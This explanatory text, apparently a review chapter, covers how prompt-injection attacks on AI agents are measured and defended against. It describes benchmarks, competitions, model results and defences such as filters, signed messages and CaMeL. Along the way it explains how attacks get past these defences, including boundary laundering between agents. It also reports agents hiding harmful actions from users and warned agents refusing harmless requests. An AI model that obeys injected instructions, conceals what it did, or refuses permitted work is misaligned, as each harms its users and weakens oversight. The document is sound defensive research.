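Evaluators usually measure an agent's resistance to injection by the attack success rate. This rate isn't enough to judge an agent, because no attacker can hijack an agent that never calls a tool. Evaluators therefore also measure how often the agent completes its user's task, both on clean material (task success without attack) and on material that contains an injected instruction (task success under attack).

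### Why one rate misleads

The table shows invented results for four agents on the same tasks.

| Agent | Task success without attack | Task success under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never calls a tool | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stops work when a text seems to give it orders | 80% | 5% | 0% |
| Carries out both the user's task and the attacker's | 80% | 78% | 90% |
| Ignores injected instructions | 80% | 78% | 1% |

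The first two agents have the lowest attack success rate, but the first is useless and anyone who can send the second an email can stop its work. The third and fourth agents match on both measures of task success and differ only in attack success rate. Inactivity affects real tests too, since part of Claude Haiku 4.5's perfect record in Rashidi's experiment came from runs in which it called no tools.

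The rate also depends on what counts as a successful attack. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) usually counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16 percent of attempts, and its reply concealed the action in about 53 percent of those, so its published rate is 8.5 percent. The 16 percent figure is more useful to a company that wants to prevent the action itself.

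### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

InjecAgent, a benchmark from 2024, tests how an agent responds just after it has read an injected instruction. Each case contains a user's request and a ready-made tool response with the instruction inside. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the tool the attacker wants. A data theft attack succeeds only if the agent makes two calls, one to fetch the data and one to send it. The benchmark combines 17 user tools with 62 attacker tools, which gives 1,054 cases. In the first results, a GPT-4 agent followed the instruction in 24 percent of cases, and nearly twice as often when extra text stressed that it should.

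AgentDojo, also from 2024, tests agents on whole tasks in simulated settings, such as an email account or a bank. One program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, for example by looking for the right meeting in the calendar, and another checks whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. The original version combined 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases with attacks.

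AgentDojo reports all three rates. It counts a task as completed under attack only if the agent also avoids the attacker's side effects, so the third agent in the table could score at most 10 percent by this measure instead of 78. In the first results, agents completed less than 66 percent of the tasks when there was no attack, and attacks on the best agents succeeded in less than 25 percent of cases.

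Dziemian and colleagues note that neither benchmark covers coding agents or agents that operate a computer through its screen. Both benchmarks are also old for this field. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning they scored too close to perfect for the tests to show further improvement.

### Repeated attempts

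If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each injection attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent over 10 attempts and 63 percent over 100. The success rate for single attempts is therefore a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

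Measured rates usually rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The next table compares measured and predicted rates, using figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from VentureBeat on Opus 4.6, and from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The tests differ, so the table can't be used to rank the models.

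| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks from Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| The same | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

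This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack succeeds 2 percent of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the rest. A single attempt then succeeds 1 percent of the time on average, but 100 attempts per scenario succeed at least once in only 43 percent of scenarios, because repeated attempts always fail in the harder half.

Attempts can also depend on each other in other ways. Under greedy decoding, resending the same text usually produces the same result, so the second attempt adds almost nothing to the attacker's chance of success. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

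### How sure a low rate is

Suppose 20 attacks on an agent all fail. If the true success rate were 16 percent, this would still happen about 3 percent of the time, because 0.84^20 is 0.03. The Wilson interval, a common formula for a 95 percent confidence interval, accordingly runs from 0 to 16 percent. When all n attempts fail, its upper limit is

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

An evaluator therefore needs about 380 failed attacks, and no successes, to bring the limit down to 1 percent.

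This formula also assumes independent attempts. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts in each of 20 scenarios and they all fail. The formula gives an upper limit of 0.2 percent for 2,000 attempts. But if the agent always responds the same way within a scenario, the 2,000 attempts provide no more information than 20, and the limit is again 16 percent.

Published intervals can be too narrow for this reason. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 3.13% (95% interval 2.96% to 3.31%) for attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen. The interval is narrow because participants made many attempts, but they made them in only eight scenarios, and a few skilled participants disproportionately affected the results. Eight other scenarios could easily give a rate outside that interval.

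### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A fixed test runs the same stored attacks on every model. This takes little work and is easy to repeat, but the score depends on where the attacks came from. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against at least one model. Those that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded 0 percent of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, so a benchmark built only from them would have made Opus 4.5 look immune. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models.

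A stored attack that once worked may fail when an evaluator repeats it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks on the model where each had first succeeded, many didn't work reliably.

An adaptive attacker changes the attack to suit the defence and learns from earlier failures. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who knew how the defence worked and had plenty of computing power. Three of the four kinds of attack were automated, using gradients, reinforcement learning or search. These methods repeatedly proposed attack texts, scored the results and used the scores to improve the next ones. The fourth kind came from people in an online competition with more than 500 participants.

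The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the success rates in most of the original evaluations were near zero. The detector of perturbed images described earlier failed in a similar way once attackers designed perturbations to evade it.

The 12 defences include some against jailbreaks, so the result isn't only about prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on the benchmarks its own developers had used, so the attack success rates can't be used to rank the defences. They didn't try to measure how hard each defence was to break, so a rate above 90 percent doesn't show how many attempts a real attacker would need.

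In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues still considered expert humans better than automated attackers at finding injections. They note that one standard gradient method takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise only 20 tokens. OpenAI has since trained GPT-Red, a language model that writes attacks and improves through self-play.

### Public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1 percent of the time on average and direct attacks 5.7 percent. These averages can't be shares of all attempts, because both are higher than the overall success rate of about 3.4 percent (62,000 out of 1.8 million).

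The competition also produced a benchmark. With 10 queries for each target behaviour, the attack success rate approached 100 percent for most models. The attacks also worked on models outside the competition, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026 covered only indirect injection. Excluding duplicates, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 percent, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Attack success rates correlated only weakly with scores on a science test, and the correlation wasn't statistically significant. A model's developer seemed to matter more than its capability.

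Participants submitted only 67,634 of their attempts for judging. Successes made up 12.8 percent of submissions but 3.2 percent of all attempts. The published rates use attempts, which is probably the better choice because participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit and would rarely have submitted an obvious failure.

An agent can have a low attack success rate per attempt and still be vulnerable in many scenarios. Only 0.5 percent of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants found at least one attack that worked in 13 of 37 scenarios. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found at least one in every scenario.

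The rules favored the attackers, who could read the conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The attack was also always in material the agent had received. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn. The bound isn't strict, because better attackers might have found more attacks. An attacker who can adapt to the agent's responses over several turns might also do better.

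### Results for recent models

Developers now publish the results of injection tests in system cards, the safety reports they release with new models. Some results come from the developer's own tests and others from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the 2026 competition.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains both kinds. In OpenAI's own test, which uses attacks written by GPT-Red, Astra resisted indirect injections in 99.79 percent of queries (an attack success rate of 0.21 percent), up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor. But OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the model may do better against this attacker than against unfamiliar ones.

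Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions, covering coding, tool use and computer use. The estimated chance of at least one attack succeeding within 15 attempts, averaged over scenarios, was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tested version of Astra had safeguards enabled, which may account for part of the difference.

On Gray Swan's benchmark, Claude Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0 percent within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 percent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 16.5 percent for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another developer. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5.

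Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's software. If the scenarios are independent, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the per-scenario attack success rate runs from 0 to 2.9 percent.

An agent's measured resistance to injection can come mostly from the product's safeguards. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browser agent running Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. A developer who uses the same model in other software can't assume the lower rate will apply.

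Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker compares models from many developers, including Google's newest. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives success rates within 15 attacks of 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 percent for its Gemini 4 Carbon, with slightly higher rates for Anthropic's models. The highest rate was 94.3 percent, for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which also has openly available weights, had a rate of 64.7 percent, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

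### Figures that can't be compared

GPT-5.6 Sol has at least three published rates for indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports an average of 3.77 percent from OpenAI's own test. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the rate within 15 attempts is 20.0 percent in the comparison with Opus 5 and 27.0 percent in the comparison with Astra. The gap between the two Gray Swan rates suggests that the comparisons used different attacks or different versions of Sol. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

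Opus 5's 2.0 percent and Astra's 8.5 percent come from different tests, so they don't show that Astra is about four times as vulnerable. Sol appears in both tests, which allows a rougher comparison. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's and Astra's was about a third, which still favours Opus 5 if whatever changed between the tests affected all the models in the same proportion. Neither result can be compared directly with Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3 percent, because the tracker may use other attacks.

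Claude Opus 4.5's measured resistance to injection depends heavily on the test used. The browser results in this table come from Anthropic, which gave an adaptive automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 competition | Successes per attempt | 0.5% |
| 2026 competition | Scenarios with at least one success | 35% |
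| Rerun of 2,679 successful attacks | Successes per attack | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan's strong attacks | At least one success in 100 attempts | 63% |
| Anthropic's browser test, no safeguards | Successes per attack the model encountered | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's browser test, improved safeguards | Successes per attack the model encountered | 1.4% |

All six figures may be correct, but only the last two can be compared directly, because only the safeguards changed between them. Anthropic's rate also excludes attacks the model never encountered. In ordinary use, the model never reads some planted attacks, as the earlier tests of each stage showed, so a smaller share of planted attacks would succeed.

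The type of task can matter as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while 200 attempts through a graphical interface produced the 78.6 percent figure in the earlier table. In the 2026 competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 16.2 percent for computer use and 8.9 percent for tool use. Three models in that competition couldn't process images and skipped the computer-use scenarios, so their overall rates cover an easier or harder mix of tasks than the other models' rates do.

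### What a final score leaves out

An attack success rate gives every success the same weight. In the 2026 competition, an agent that marked an email about a contract deadline as read could count the same as one that put a backdoor into a program. Suppose one agent obeys 5 percent of injections, losing $10 each time it obeys, and another obeys 0.5 percent, losing $10,000 each time. The first agent's attack success rate is ten times as high, but its expected loss per attempt is 50 cents, compared with $50 for the second.

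The rate also covers only what happens before the test ends. In the 2026 competition, each attempt lasted one turn. If an agent in such a test saves an injected instruction to its memory but doesn't act on it, the attack normally counts as a failure, even though the agent may load the instruction and obey it a week later.

Testing an agent on its own can't show how far an injected instruction would spread. Two agents may each carry out the attacker's action in 2 percent of attempts, while one of them also copies the instruction into every document it writes. To detect the difference, an evaluator has to check the documents and give them to other agents.

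Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on agents that update their own memories, tools or skills in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*. They argue that measuring whether an attack succeeds or is immediately blocked doesn't show whether its cause has been removed. A single success proves that an attack works, but proving recovery requires checking every place where the instruction, or something derived from it, could become active again. They found little evidence on how to repair what an agent has derived from a bad instruction, and few tests of whether the influence returns once the agent resumes learning.

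## What stops an instruction between stages

A defence against prompt injection makes an injected instruction less likely to get through at least one stage between reading and action. It can act when an agent reads outside text, writes something that others will read, or is about to use a tool. Most defences at the reading stage depend on a model recognising or ignoring an attack. At the action stage, ordinary software can enforce a rule regardless of how the attacker words the instruction. No defence covers the whole path, and those in *Kill-Chain Canaries* failed when the attack used a channel they didn't monitor.

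### When the agent reads outside text

The simplest defences change how outside text appears in the context. Spotlighting marks or encodes it, for example by putting a special character between the words of a web page, to help the model distinguish it from the user's request. Sandwich prompting repeats the user's task after the outside text, so that the attacker's instruction isn't the last one in the context. Neither needs a second model or new training, but the model can still follow instructions in the outside text.

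A filter is meant to remove injected instructions before they reach the agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DataFilter, a separate model that takes both the user's request and the outside text as input. It needs the request because a sentence such as "send the form to head office" may be the information the user wants. Filtering requires an extra model call for each text, and the filter may delete something the user needs.

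Software vendors often advertise that a filter catches 95 percent of attacks. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison calls that a failing grade in web security, where attackers look for the remaining 5 percent.

Adding a second filter may help much less than its own test results suggest. The share of injected instructions that get past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses)

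Suppose two filters in a pipeline each miss 10 percent of injected instructions. If their misses are independent, 1 percent of instructions get past both, but if they miss the same instructions, 10 percent do. Filters trained on the same collection of known attacks may well miss similar attacks, so a developer should test the second filter on the attacks that the first one missed.

Developers who can train the agent's model can also teach it to rank instructions by source. In the training examples, a command in a tool output conflicts with the user's request, and the model learns to prefer answers that follow the user. This resistance applies on every call, but it may fail when an instruction reaches the model through the agent's own notes, which look more trustworthy than a web page. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that marking, filtering and training all rely on learned behaviour and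 give no hard guarantee. Attackers have broken most published defences by adapting to them.

### What warnings cost in cooperation

Another option is to warn agents about suspicious messages, but an agent warned this way may also refuse reasonable requests. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. After the agents started work, one received a malicious instruction intended to cause an explosion. The attack succeeded if any agent ran code that would start the dangerous reaction. The first agent targeted was never the lab manager or the one that controlled the robot, so the instruction usually had to spread to other agents for the attack to succeed.

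The researchers ran 36 simulations for each combination of model and defence. In a separate test, they gave agents unusual but harmless instructions and counted how often the agents complied.

| Defence | Simulations without the dangerous reaction | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Prompt tells agents to beware of suspicious messages | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Prompt also tells agents to stop malicious instructions from spreading | 87.8% | 60.7% |
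| False memory of refusing a malicious request | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory of refusing and warning colleagues | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The warnings in the prompt prevented the reaction in about 11 percent more of the simulations, but reduced compliance with harmless instructions by 26 to 35 percentage points. The trade-off was clearest in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, where both warnings stopped every attack but compliance fell from 91.7 percent to 26.1 percent with one warning and 16.7 percent with the other. GPT-3.5 Turbo became less secure with the warnings, but this could be chance because each figure comes from only 36 simulations.

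Peigné and colleagues call these false memories vaccines. Each described a different attack from the one in the test, such as a request to send the laboratory's microscope to some address. The vaccines didn't measurably reduce cooperation, so resistance doesn't always make agents less cooperative. But the study measured cooperation only roughly, by whether agents followed odd instructions, and didn't measure whether the laboratory's normal work suffered. It also used only 12 attack texts and OpenAI models that are now old.

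### When an agent writes or relays

A summary that leaves out an injected instruction protects agents that read only the summary, but not agents that act on the original text. The summary may also omit details that later agents need. Whether the instruction disappears depends on the model that writes the summary, as the tests with markers showed.

A fixed data format is more reliable because it leaves less room for an instruction. If a step can output only one of five categories, an attacker can at most make it choose the wrong category. An email address field keeps out commands, but it accepts the attacker's address as well as the right one. A free-text "comments" field can still carry instructions. Fixed formats also suit only tasks whose possible outputs the developer knows in advance.

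In Paul and Nandy's six-agent system, a program checked the format and length of every message entering or leaving an agent, and a small classifier screened for text that read like an instruction. This sanitising reduced the success rate of indirect attacks from 43 to 9.5 percent and added 12 milliseconds per message.

The classifier wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of harmless material. If that rate applies to each message independently, about 29 percent of harmless runs with 15 messages would have at least one message flagged and could be interrupted.

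Paul and Nandy also tested signed messages. Each agent signs what it sends with a cryptographic key, and the recipient sets aside any message without a valid signature. Every message also records which agent wrote it, which task it came from and which agents contributed earlier. The success rate of attacks between agents fell from 31 to 2.8 percent, and each message took 3 milliseconds longer.

An improvement this large is surprising, because a signature shows who sent a message, not whether an attacker misled the sender. An agent that copies an instruction from a web page signs it like any other message. The record of origin could help if recipients gave less authority to messages based on outside text, but Paul and Nandy don't describe such a rule.

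The 2.8 percent is also hard to reconcile with their account of signing, which they say prevents three of the four methods of attack between agents. The fourth, long messages that crowd out instructions, succeeded 28 percent of the time without the defence. If signing had stopped the other three completely and left this one unchanged, the average over all four would be 7 percent. So the fourth method must also have become less successful, and they don't explain why signing would cause that.

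Signing also requires agents to know which keys to trust. One company can arrange this for its own agents, but agents from different companies need a shared system. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes BlockA2A, which gives agents verifiable identities, keeps audit logs on a blockchain and can revoke an agent's access.

None of these checks applies to a channel the developer doesn't know about. In the test where one mini-SWE-agent container read a file from another, Wu and colleagues blocked the read by removing the receiving container's network access. The container could still run code locally, but this fix wouldn't work for an agent that needs the internet.

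### When the agent acts

Narrow permissions limit the damage when an instruction has passed every earlier stage. Paul and Nandy gave each agent only the tools its role required, and software outside the model enforced the limits. Under these limits, no attack got an agent to call a tool outside its role. But the success rate of indirect attacks fell only to 34 percent, presumably because an agent can also misuse the tools it is allowed to use. Narrow permissions add no delay, but someone has to predict which tools each agent will need.

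Human approval is a check at the last stage, whatever route the instruction took. The harness pauses before a risky action until the user confirms it. This works only if the user reads confirmation requests carefully. Willison (2025) warns in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that people who see such requests constantly start approving everything. He cites Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

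A third approach is to restrict which abilities an agent can have at the same time. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instruction to find the user's data and send it out. Removing any one prevents this kind of theft, though not other harms, such as deleting files.

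The restriction has to apply to the whole pipeline. If one agent reads web pages, another searches private files and a third sends email, the pipeline has all three abilities even though no single agent does. The drawback is that many useful assistants need all three. An email assistant, for example, reads private messages, receives text from strangers and sends replies.

Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft that makes the same kind of trade-off. Its designs prevent agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks so that, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with serious consequences.

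### Four defences in one test

Paul and Nandy tested signing, sanitising and narrow permissions separately and together. They also tested a monitor that has a record of which agents normally exchange messages and flags unusual recipients, volumes or sequences. The table gives attack success rates.

| Defence | Direct | Indirect | Between agents | Cascading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the system prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
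| Signed messages with a record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitising | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Narrow permissions | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring of messages | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Each defence works best on a different type of attack. Signing messages does not stop indirect attacks, because an attacker who poisons a document doesn't need to forge a message. The monitor prevents 84 percent of cascading attacks, which tend to produce unusual traffic, but few indirect ones. A warning also helps only if something then stops the problem. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, no response to a warning removed the error.

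The results also give a rough check on whether the defences miss the same attacks, as in the two-filter example. If their effects were independent, the combination would let through 6.6 percent of indirect attacks and 1.3 percent of cascading ones, but the measured rates were 4.6 and 3.4 percent. Some cascading attacks may therefore get past several defences for the same reason, although the difference is only about three of 150 attempts.

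Paul and Nandy report an overall rate of 4.2 percent with all four defences, down from 31.2 percent. Averaging the last row over the 14 attack methods gives 3.2 percent, so one of the published figures is probably wrong.

The greater uncertainty is how the defences would perform against an attacker who knew about them. Paul and Nandy tested them with their fixed set of attack texts, which they had revised to get past the instructions in the system prompt but had not adapted to the new defences. They acknowledge that adaptive attackers might do better. They also report delays and false alarms, but not how many ordinary tasks the defended system completed.

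### One email task in CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". CaMeL prevents outside text from determining which tools the agent calls, and checks where data came from before the agent uses it in an action. It does this without trying to recognise attacks.

CaMeL builds on Willison's (2023) *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. In that pattern, a privileged model reads the user's request and controls the tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call any tools, and the privileged model never reads its output. CaMeL adds an interpreter, a program that carries out the plan and tracks the data.

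Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model reads only this request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a three-step plan in a restricted form of Python that already contains the reminder's text. The interpreter then runs the plan.

| Step | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Get the latest email | The interpreter calls the mail tool and stores the email | Untrusted, from the mailbox |
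| Find Bob's address | The quarantined model reads the email and returns one address | Untrusted, because it comes from the email |
| Send the reminder | The interpreter checks the recipient before it calls the mail tool | The check uses the address's label |

An instruction in the email to delete the inbox has no effect, because the quarantined model has no tool for deleting messages, the privileged model never reads the instruction, and the plan has no deletion step.

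A cleverer attacker tells the quarantined model to return a different address. The model may do so, and the result passes the format check because it is a valid address. The plan is still correct, but it would now send Bob's reminder to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues identified this weakness in Willison's original design, and CaMeL's labels guard against it. The interpreter sends the message automatically only if the user already trusts the recipient's address. Otherwise, it can ask the user to approve the message.

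*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the labels record both a value's sources and who may read it. Each policy is a short program that allows or refuses one tool call. If the plan attached a private document, a policy could also check that the recipient was allowed to read it.

The quarantined model's task is easier, so the model can be smaller and might run on the user's own computer. The company that provides the privileged model would then never receive the email. But somebody has to write and update the policies, and strict policies produce more requests for approval.

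### What CaMeL costs and what it misses

CaMeL's policies can block a large share of ordinary tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With the policies on, it completed 18 of 48 runs (37.5 percent) with each of the two models tested, about half its success rate without the policies. With policies, it also completed 7 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. Many of these tasks require an agent to act on untrusted data, for example by paying a bill whose details are in a file.

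Every attack in the banking tests failed when the policies were on. Setting the plan in advance was enough to stop many of them. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the user's task gave the agent no reason to make the tool calls or read the files that the attack needed, so only the other 47 tested whether the labels worked.

The labels record where data came from, not whether it is true. An attacker can therefore make the quarantined model report the wrong meeting time, and a correct plan will pass the error on. Even without an injected instruction, the model can report false information if the document contains it.

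Garby and colleagues found an example with their own agent, which also tracks where data came from but can deliberately mark untrusted data as trusted. The attack succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A policy could forbid payments based on files, but that would make the user's task impossible. Debenedetti and colleagues consider this kind of attack outside CaMeL's scope.

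A user's request can also undermine the separation between plan and data. In one task, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's privileged model wrote the plan from the user's request alone, but the plan had a separate branch for each tool, so an attacker who controlled the file's contents could choose which tool ran. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policies off.

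The label tracking can also miss a secret that a variable reveals by staying the same. Suppose a program changes a variable only if the user's bank balance is low. If the variable doesn't change, the balance must be high, but CaMeL labels only the variables that a program changes. Garby and colleagues show how a longer version of this program could reveal the balance through an email that the policies allow. An attacker can't normally write the plan, so this is probably more of a gap in the guarantee than an easy route for attack. The software for Garby and colleagues' own agent comes with a computer-checked proof that rules out such gaps.

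*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three further weaknesses: trust in the initial prompt, manipulation of the output, and side channels such as timing. The first matters whenever a user pastes text from elsewhere into a request, because the privileged model treats any attacker's instructions in that text as the user's.

Each policy also checks only one tool call at a time, just before it happens. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates security alerts and must get approval before it disconnects a computer. If the plan has no approval step, the agent does all the analysis and fails at the end. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the possible paths through the plan before anything runs. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that path as feedback and tries to repair the plan. The check treats loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe plans.

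### Why protected agents can be unsafe together

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent and can fail when agents call each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents running GPT-5.2. A database agent looked up information, a notification agent sent messages, and an orchestrator called the other two as tools. CaMeL protected each agent, with no policies enabled. The user asked for a Slack message to Julie summarizing the job applicants, but the attacker had hidden in the database an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

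The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the database's contents as untrusted, and their plans didn't change. The orchestrator's quarantined model summarised the data, but the summary kept the attacker's instruction, and the orchestrator included it in its request to the notification agent. That agent treats whatever the orchestrator sends as its user's request, so its privileged model read the instruction and added an email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next.

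A guarantee that untrusted data won't affect any agent's plan can fail when agents call each other in a hierarchy. If an agent reads untrusted data and puts it into a request to another agent, the second agent's plan depends on that data. If the first agent can only report to a parent, the parent can put the data into a new request to the same agent. When agents can pass on results in these ways, every such system with at least two agents and one untrusted source provably has some user request that breaks the guarantee. The proof doesn't show how common such requests are.

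Peters-Gill and colleagues solve the problem with a protocol, multi-CaMeL, that splits each request into a message, which the receiving agent's privileged model can read, and data, which only that agent's program and quarantined model can use. The interpreter rejects any request whose message depends on a tool's output. In the example, the message would ask the notification agent to send the attached summary to Julie, and the summary would be sent as data.

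They tested this on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. The table gives attack success rates over 949 cases per model and arrangement.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL for each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
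| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately stopped nearly all the attacks, and every attack that still succeeded used boundary laundering. More attacks may get through in practice, because the benchmark reuses attack goals from AgentDojo, which tests single agents, and an attacker who targeted the handover between agents could succeed more often. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that GPT-5.5's scores of zero don't show that it is immune, because stronger adaptive attacks have worked on every leading model in a large competition.

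CaMeL itself also causes most of the drop in completed tasks. On 112 tasks about industrial equipment, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. These figures exclude the effect of policies, which were off in all the tests.

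Most of the failures happened because the agents had to plan before they had any data. An ordinary agent can add a step after an unexpected result, but a CaMeL agent can only follow the branches already in its plan. In some runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the plan continued unchanged.

Multi-CaMeL's guarantee applies to agents arranged in a tree, where each has one parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory and direct messages between peer agents to future work. The protocol also protects only agents that use it. The summary sent to Julie may still contain the attacker's instruction, and her assistant could follow that instruction when reading her messages.
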